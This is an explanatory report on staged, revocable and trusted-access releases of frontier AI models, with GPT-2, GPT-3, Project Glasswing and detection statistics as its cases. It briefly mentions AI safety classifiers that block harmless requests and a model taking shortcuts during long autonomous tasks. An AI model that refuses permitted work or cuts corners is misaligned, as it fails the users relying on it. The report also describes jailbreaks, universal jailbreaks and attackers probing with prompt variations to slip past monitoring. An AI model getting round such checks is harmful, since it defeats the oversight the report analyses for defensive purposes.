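# Time-limited and revocable access as a safety control for risky AI models

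## What does it mean to release a model that can be taken back?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very big file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Its developer can let outsiders use it in two ways. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Or it can offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own servers or a cloud partner's while people send requests and receive answers over the internet. Customers reach a hosted model through a web page or through an API (application programming interface), which connects their own software to the model. The developer identifies whose software is sending a request by its API key, a secret code that the developer can cancel.

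Some developers treat hosted access as a safety control. They give a few users access, perhaps for a limited time, monitor what those users do, and can revoke access if something goes wrong.

### Why only hosted access can end

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without permission, fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their own choosing), and pass the file on. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. A licence that forbids misuse does not change this. The same problem arises when the developer never intended to release the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues,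 2024) points out that nobody can decommission a model whose weights have leaked.

With hosted access, each answer must be computed on a machine the developer controls, and the developer can refuse to run the computation. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The holder can use those rooms but owns no part of the building, and the card can stop working at any time.

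This has mattered in practice. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. Withdrawing access prevents only future use, so the groups kept whatever text, code or advice they had already obtained.

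As a middle option, a developer can ship a copy that runs only with a time-limited licence key, or train a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. Shevlane considers both and calls controlling software on someone else's computer an uphill struggle, because the developer cannot see how people use it and a motivated attacker may recover the underlying model.

### The terms

Access to a hosted model can end by expiry or by revocation. Under expiry, access stops on a set date unless someone renews it. Under revocation, access continues until someone ends it, whether for one user, a group or everyone. If the developer is distracted or reluctant to act, a risky model therefore stays available under revocation but not under expiry.

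A preview is a release that the developer labels as provisional and limits to certain users, a set period, or both. The label alone is little evidence of safety, since software companies have long offered unfinished products to early customers for commercial reasons. A trusted-access programme gives vetted people or organisations a model, or some abilities of a model, that others cannot use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) pairs vetting with continued monitoring, so that the developer can compare users' requests over time with the purpose they stated when they applied. A generally released model is available to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms. The developer can still revoke it as long as it is hosted, although many more people will object to losing it by then.

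### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Cautious release of language models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and declined to publish it in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing among the likely misuses. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), that February, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

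OpenAI called this procedure staged release. It paused between versions so that people could study each one and judge its effects. During the pauses, selected partners worked with the larger versions. A group at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute looked into how terrorists and extremists might use it. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan for the largest version. Neither changed the plan, and OpenAI published the largest version after seeing no significant misuse.

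Staging of this kind could stop only the next step. If someone had discovered in September 2019 that the August version of GPT-2 was dangerous, OpenAI could only have held back the November one. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, also brings out a weakness in the inference from small models to large ones. Developers withhold a larger model because people can misuse it in ways they cannot misuse the smaller one, so a few months without apparent misuse of the smaller model is limited evidence about the larger. Other groups were also catching up. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and Shevlane puts the arrival of open replications at four to seven months after the first announcement.

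OpenAI took a different route in June 2020 with GPT-3, a much more capable successor, keeping the weights private and selling access through an API. OpenAI (2020) described the launch as "a private beta rather than general availability", and The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the beta would be free and last two months, making it an early case of a time-limited preview. Customers had to apply. Before an application built on GPT-3 could go live, OpenAI's staff asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI reserved the right to cut off uses such as harassment, spam and disguised political campaigning. It relaxed the entry rules over time, and by early 2022 anyone in an approved country could sign up.

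Safety was one of three reasons OpenAI gave for choosing an API. The first two were that selling access would help pay for its research and that few organisations could afford to run models of this size themselves. The third was that nobody could predict all the model's uses, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with access that could be adjusted later. The thesis adds that the API began as an internal research tool and became a product when staff noticed how good it was. This doesn't refute the safety argument, but OpenAI had good commercial reasons to keep the weights anyway, so its choice is weak evidence that revocable access works.

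### Lending the use without the information

Shevlane called the new arrangement structured access. It treats a model as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, while an API lets them use the tool without giving them the information.

Shevlane argues that developers cannot publish only the harmless part of the information about a model, because a user either knows too little to run the model at all or knows enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft's researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could not generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot. GPT-2's staged release was similarly crude, since a smaller model is worse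 at nearly everything, whether harmful or beneficial. Shevlane therefore classes the staged release as selective disclosure of information rather than structured access.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. The second kind includes protecting the weights from theft and limiting how many answers a customer can collect, because someone could train a new model on those answers (distillation).

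The most important consequence of API access here is that the developer can reverse its decisions. In 1980 David Collingridge argued that society usually learns a new technology's effects only after it is too late to undo the deployment. An API helps with both parts of this dilemma because the developer can see how people use the model and can change or withdraw access. It can offer its largest model on the first day and narrow the permitted uses afterwards, which is roughly the reverse of GPT-2's staged release. Shevlane acknowledges the objection that this gives AI companies a great deal of power, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

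The two approaches have since partly merged. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers of models near the frontier begin with hosted or otherwise restricted access, and publish weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. The revocable phase then serves as a trial for the irrevocable one. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

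### The safety argument, link by link

The case for a revocable release comes down to a chain of five steps:

1. A limited group uses the model.
2. Problems appear in that use.
3. Someone notices them.
4. The developer can still act.
5. Acting removes the danger.

The chain fails if any one of its five links fails. If each link worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Real links are neither that uniform nor independent, but the arithmetic shows why evidence for one link does little for the others, and why each has to be judged separately. For example, an excellent off switch doesn't help if nobody has noticed the problem.

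Limits on who can use a model and efforts to detect misuse can fail together, as they did in GPT-3's first year. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, wanted to find out whether the model could write blog posts that readers would take for human work. Porr had no access to the API, but a doctoral student who did agreed to run the prompts and send back the results, so more people were using the model than OpenAI thought. Porr published roughly a post a day for two weeks, and one of them reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. The experiment ended because Porr got bored or had made the point, and Shevlane reports that OpenAI did not step in. It is hard to see how it could have, since a self-help article looks the same on the server whether or not its readers will know that a machine wrote it.

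The third link held better with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3 to continue the player's story. In April 2021 OpenAI's monitoring detected players who were generating sexually explicit stories about children. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had anticipated political content but was somewhat surprised by this. Monitoring probably worked here because the misuse was visible in the text itself.

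Whether problems appear depends a good deal on who gets access. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, a look back at two years of the API, found that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. This supports early outside use, since laboratory research alone had led the company to worry about the wrong things. But a small group of approved customers will not try everything. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) makes this point about staged release and proposes that a neutral board choose the early users. Such a board would also help because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

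The fourth link requires both private weights and a developer willing to act. Forbidding a previously allowed use disrupts paying customers, and Shevlane expects companies to look for a milder remedy. For example, OpenAI asked the makers of the game AI Dungeon for a filter and left the game running. Players then complained that the filter blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

The last link depends partly on people the developer doesn't control. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that if one rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to it. The hacking groups that OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted lost their access to GPT-4, but they did not necessarily stop hacking or using AI. The link also weakens over time. According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for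 around $20.

### Does every model need a cautious release?

*Staged release*, an early critique posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that the term had grown vague since GPT-2. For hosted models, it could mean offering a weaker version first, admitting few users at first, or initially switching off some features. The post is sceptical of all three because most new models are only slightly better than those already available, so introducing them gradually achieves little. It adds that a developer would have little need for staging if it tested thoroughly before release, left a margin for error, resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and monitored for misuse.

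The author granted two large exceptions. First, no developer seemed to be doing all those other things very well. Second, staging becomes more important once models enter what the post calls the danger zone, where even a smallish advance could enable catastrophic misuse. The author tentatively asked that frontier models start without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (added software that helps a model carry out longer tasks), or that full access go only to trusted users or to a group small enough to watch closely.

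A reply to the post accepted that a model which does little more than its predecessors needs no staging, provided it has no unpatched weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would find. It insisted on staging for any model whose developer claims it matches or exceeds the current frontier, and on not publishing such a model's weights straight away. Both the post and the reply make the need for staging depend on the size of the jump in capability. This is a practical problem because the developer has to estimate that jump before release, using the same tests whose unreliability was a reason for staging.

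By 2026 there was a plausible example of a large jump in capability. *Proposal*, a forum post urging other developers to copy Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model, credits the project with giving advance warning of a measurable spike in cybersecurity capability. The post is advocacy, but if it is right, the case supports the reply. However, the benefit it describes came from giving a few people access first, and Anthropic would have gained it even if it could never have revoked that access.

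## How are previews and trusted-access programmes set up?

Anyone setting up a restricted release has to decide whom to admit, how to check them, what they may do, which safeguards to relax for them and how much of their activity to record. They also have to decide when access ends and what would justify admitting more people. In 2026 developers were fairly precise about admission and monitoring, but much vaguer about how access would end. The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, launched on 7 April.

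### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives Mythos Preview's exceptional skill at breaking into software as the main reason for not selling it to everyone.

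Anthropic chose the users itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for weaknesses and run penetration tests (simulated attacks). It promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Defenders and attackers start with the same search for flaws, so much of the protection had to come from the choice of partners.

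On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly quadrupling the group in eight weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This selects the organisations that most need the model, but some of them, such as a water company with poor computer security, might not guard it well. Anthropic therefore also made each newcomer meet its security requirements before getting access.

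Its conditions for wider release were looser. In April Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of that class at scale once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It would first try new safeguards on a less capable model, where a failure would do less harm. That order is sensible, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to perform. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released a Mythos-class model to the public with safeguards it called robust enough.

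These statements can be reconciled because Anthropic in effect released the model while holding back most of its cybersecurity ability. Under the earlier statement, safeguards had to be both strong and precise, but Anthropic admitted that those it shipped a week later were imprecise and would block some harmless requests. It had not published a threshold, so outsiders could not check whether it had met the condition. According to the system card, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had therefore restricted the model at its own discretion and could widen access the same way.

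### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, comes with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

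Developers can also remove the safeguards one subject at a time, since a researcher designing a gene therapy, for example, doesn't need help breaking into servers. Anthropic planned a biology programme that would lift the model's biology and chemistry restrictions for researchers but keep its cybersecurity restrictions.

Pairing the models lets the developer penalise a customer without cutting it off completely. An organisation that loses access to Mythos can still use Fable for most of its work, which probably makes the developer more willing to revoke access.

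Only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, so a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that lets someone use a model as if its safeguards were absent, would give any Fable customer roughly what the vetted users have. Anyone can open a Fable account and try a jailbreak, which strangers could not do with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief early trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

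Three days after the launch, Anthropic took both models offline in response to a US government directive. It later restored them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes one model, available to everyone as Fable and to organisations that apply for access as Mythos.

Since August, customers have also been able to use Mythos without talking to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. The company's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos in the background on the customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask for a working attack. This is a tighter form of the use controls that Shevlane described, and it lets many more people benefit from the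 model. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws also shows a reader where to attack if the same code runs elsewhere.

### Who can get Mythos now

Security professionals apply for access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Before October, it had one access level and covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
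|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

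Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access also needs a credential such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one can instead offer certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

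Anthropic can check a company's registration number more easily than its security practices. Red Team applicants must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic, but an attestation is the applicant's own word. Anthropic enforces some other rules through software. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its tier's user limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

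Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems, but a security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate permission. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply to penetration testers.

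Applicants who pass the identity check may still be refused. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists several grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel an applicant organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might repurpose the capabilities. These concerns are reasonable, but they leave a lot to judgement, so applicants may find it hard to predict the result.

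Anthropic's programme for Mythos-class access is now very different from the one it announced. In April, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations it had chosen. By December, an individual bug hunter with a paid Claude plan could apply for Defense Access and might get an answer in two days. Bug hunters get a more restricted version than Glasswing partners do, so the number of users overstates how far the dangerous abilities have spread.

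Biologists waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that Fable still blocked professional biology and drug development queries, and that Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was building with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

### OpenAI's programmes and the customers of GPT-5.6 Sol

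By June, the leading developers were converging on selective access as a strategy, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to the security website AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI trained this variant of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI's vetted users therefore get a differently trained model, whereas Anthropic's get the same model with fewer classifiers.

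OpenAI also has a programme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before admitting an institution, OpenAI reviews its biosafety and security controls, among other things. Requiring an existing agreement makes applicants easier to check but excludes capable researchers at institutions without one.

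The developer normally makes the final choice in both companies' programmes, even when it consults the government, but the June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

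OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo reported by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". About 20 customers had been approved when OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June, and ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the company had not named them. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It also acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

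One clear advantage of government approval is that officials don't profit from admitting another customer. But the process was improvised. A new executive order had set up a voluntary framework for vetting models, and the government was still developing it. Axios reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. That is a loose condition for wider release, since it doesn't specify what the tests would have to show. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

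### Thirty days of logs

Monitoring extends beyond the vetted programmes. Anthropic requires customers' prompts and the model's answers to be kept for at least 30 days for all use of Mythos-class models, including Fable. The rule, in force since 9 June, mainly affected businesses that previously had zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention rule as a way to detect attacks that no single request would reveal. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, or run an espionage or extortion campaign through requests that each look harmless. Automated systems search the stored conversations for such patterns. By default no Anthropic employee can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers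 can look at flagged material, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it, and says it won't train models on it.

The thirty-day retention period is a compromise. If someone spreads an operation over three months, only the latest third of it is in storage at any time, unless a system flagged the earlier part. Keeping data for longer would help catch more slow campaigns, but it would also leave more confidential material that could be stolen.

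Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept even 30 days, so Anthropic is planning an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to see the conversations.

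This should work well against a thief using a bank's credentials, since the bank knows its own staff and wants to catch the intruder. It looks weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the suspect. OpenAI has been testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the prompts or answers behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong, though it might struggle to judge a warning without seeing the text.

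Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable for internal business use. Real-time classifiers still check their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends the exception to eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero retention. So, although they have passed extra checks, some of the people with the fewest cybersecurity restrictions are for now also exempt from the log storage meant to reveal misuse across many requests.

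### Do previews actually end?

Project Glasswing had no closing date. Anthropic expected the work to continue "for many months" and promised a public report within 90 days, but neither statement limited how long anyone would have access. If partners' free credits ran out, they would start paying. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier without requiring fresh approval for current models. An expiry date would have forced Anthropic to review each organisation and decide whether to renew its access.

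The dates that do exist mostly protect customers from losing a model too soon. They set the earliest day a model might be withdrawn, whereas a safety expiry would set the latest day it could be used. Amazon Web Services' page *Claude Mythos Preview* gives the model's end of life as no sooner than 7 April 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Mythos Preview as deprecated from the day Mythos 5 came out, meaning that users should move to a successor. The tentative retirement date for Mythos 5.2 is "not sooner than" 9 November 2027.

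In the Cyber Verification Program's Defense Access tier, API keys must currently expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From 15 December 2026, the tier will replace API keys with more secure ways of signing in. An organisation's permission to use the model continues until Anthropic narrows or withdraws it. Anthropic says it may do this at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

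When Fable 5 launched, subscribers could use it at no extra cost until a firm date, 22 June, after which they would need to buy usage credits. The limit was due to a shortage of computing capacity, and Anthropic said it would extend the period if it could. For the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, Altman told staff that wider release might come a "couple of weeks later" if all went well.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025 and warned from the start that it might not keep such a large and expensive model in its API. In April it gave developers three months' notice, and in July it ended API access. OpenAI explained that its newer GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks at much lower cost. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5. Some ChatGPT subscribers kept GPT-4.5 after the API shutdown, which suggests that OpenAI did not consider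 the model dangerous.

GPT-4.5 shows that a developer can end a preview on schedule when keeping it running costs money. An expiry date meant for safety would have to hold even when the model is popular and profitable and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Can the label excuse weaker disclosure?

Critics of previews also worry that developers use the label to delay telling the public about risks. For example, on 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an "experimental" version without a model card, the document that summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google opened the model to free users of its Gemini app within days, but didn't publish the card until 16 April.

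Google's Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that the company had held back the model card because the release was experimental. She said that experimental releases put a model out in a limited way to gather feedback, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model's safety, including by trying to make it misbehave. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

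Google's defence is stronger against the charge that it failed to test Gemini 2.5 Pro than against the charge that it failed to disclose its testing. A missing model card doesn't prove that Google skipped the tests, and Google published one before it declared the model generally available in June. But the argument that the release was limited fails once anyone with a free account can use the model. For three weeks, outside researchers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro but could not read how Google had assessed it.

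Other previews show that the delay was avoidable. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 on the day its research preview began. Anthropic published more than 240 pages on Mythos Preview at launch, although only a few dozen organisations could use the model. Anthropic said this was the first time it had issued a system card for a model without making it generally available.

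## How much use does it take for a preview to reveal a rare problem?

OpenAI hoped to widen access to GPT-5.6 Sol after a couple of weeks. Whether two weeks is long enough to find a problem depends mainly on how rare the problem is and how heavily people use the model.

Let p be the fraction of uses in which the problem occurs, where a use might be one question and its answer, and let n be the number of uses during the preview. Assume for now that the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds in another. Each use is then free of the problem with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the problem occurs at least once is:

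1 − (1 − p)^n

If a problem occurs in a fraction p of uses, a developer needs about 3/p uses for a 95% chance that it occurs at least once. After n uses without the problem, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 3/n of uses.

### A two-week example

Suppose a problem occurs once in 100,000 uses, and 1,000 testers each use the model 20 times a day for 14 days. Together they use it 280,000 times, and the chance that the problem occurs at least once is about 94%.

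But an occurrence only helps if someone notices it. If reviewers notice one occurrence in ten, they would notice the problem about once in a million uses, and the chance that they notice it at all during the preview falls to about 24%. The developer would then probably go ahead with general release. At 10 million uses a day, the problem would occur about 100 times a day, and the public would match the preview's two weeks of use in about 40 minutes.

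The table shows how long the same 1,000 testers would need for a 95% chance of finding problems of different rarity.

| Rate of the problem | Uses needed | Days if reviewers notice every case | Days if they notice one in ten | Cases per day after general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 | 150 | 100 |
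| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 150 | 1,500 | 10 |

These testers could not realistically show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. To be confident that it would happen less than once a year at 10 million uses a day, they would have to use the model for about 1,500 years without seeing it.

One sighting may not be enough either, because a strange answer can look like a fluke. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) assumed that their automated audit would reliably recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They audited about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. Because they required ten cases and allowed for up to ten new kinds, this ruled out only problems more common than about 1 in 35,000. If a single case had been enough,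 the 3/n rule would have given a limit of about 1 in 230,000. In the two-week example, the chance of ten occurrences is below 0.1%.

### Similar users, short tasks and slow harm

One person tends to ask for the same sort of thing repeatedly, so real uses aren't independent. Suppose the problem arises only in a kind of work that one user in 2,000 does, and affects one in 50 of that user's requests. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000, but the preview now has only about a 39% chance of revealing the problem, even with perfect reviewers, because it may be that none of the 1,000 testers does that work. Extending the preview barely helps, but using 2,000 testers for one week instead, with the same total number of uses, raises the chance to about 61%.

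In programmes such as Project Glasswing, a modest number of organisations do similar defensive work, so their thousands of employees may use the model in less varied ways than the headcount suggests.

Some problems appear only in long tasks. For example, a model may start taking shortcuts after working alone for a day. If this happens in 1 in 1,000 day-long tasks, the developer needs about 3,000 such tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it, and the 280,000 short conversations don't count toward that total.

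Harm can also take time to show. A security flaw in code that the model writes today may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. If a problem takes ten days to become visible, a two-week preview can reveal only cases from its first four days. In the example, this lowers the chance of catching the problem from 94% to about 55%. A developer can partly fix this by waiting after the preview ends before deciding on wider release.

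### Testers are not attackers

For deliberate misuse, p depends on who is using the model, so better vetting makes a preview safer but less informative about misuse. A bank's security team has no wish to extort a hospital, so the rate of attempted extortion among such testers may be close to zero. If it is exactly zero, the formula gives a zero chance of detection for any n.

Even without vetting, a small group may contain no attackers. If one member of the public in 10,000 would seriously try to misuse the model, a random group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. A million customers would include about 100. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that making a system accessible to more people broadens its use but also reaches more malicious actors and affects the developer's ability to intervene.

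Attackers also keep trying after an ordinary tester would give up. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

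Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the model doing the rewording wasn't trying to trick the target. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. So a tester who asks once and gets a refusal learns little about what a patient attacker could get.

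Developers can instead pay people to attack the model, but the same arithmetic applies to their results. If successes arrived at a steady rate, 1,000 hours of Fable 5's bug bounty without a universal jailbreak would still be compatible with one about every 330 hours. A steady rate is a crude assumption, because attackers learn from earlier failures and share what works. These effects mostly make the long-run risk worse, since one successful jailbreak can be reused thousands of times overnight.

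### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

If a failure would take too many uses to appear, a developer can measure how close the model came to failing. A model that refused a thousand queries in an ordinary test might have answered some of them harmfully on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer to a given query its elicitation probability. The developer can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same query, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.

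The forecast then works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p_i, of each query i in a sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p_i), which rises as the probability rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, and read off the score that the riskiest of n future queries should reach.

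The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

The same estimates give the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one reply:

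1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

If every query has the same probability, this reduces to the basic formula. Jones and colleagues found that the total probability can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

Tests of the method used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote the requests, and several Claude models were the targets. When the forecasts extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider set of tests, some of which began with only 100 queries, the average error for the riskiest query was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways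 of giving the same help.

Accuracy within a factor of ten is impressive for such small samples, and it may be enough to tell a developer whether a risk is negligible or alarming. The longest forecasts extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. A forecast that long, based on the 280,000 uses in the example, would cover about four weeks of general release.

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and that adversaries don't adapt. They suggest building the sample from past usage or a small beta test. That seems reasonable for forecasting accidents among ordinary users. For misuse, though, a sample of requests from vetted defenders would forecast only the worst output that those defenders, rather than attackers, are likely to elicit.

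### When the sample lacks the dangerous queries

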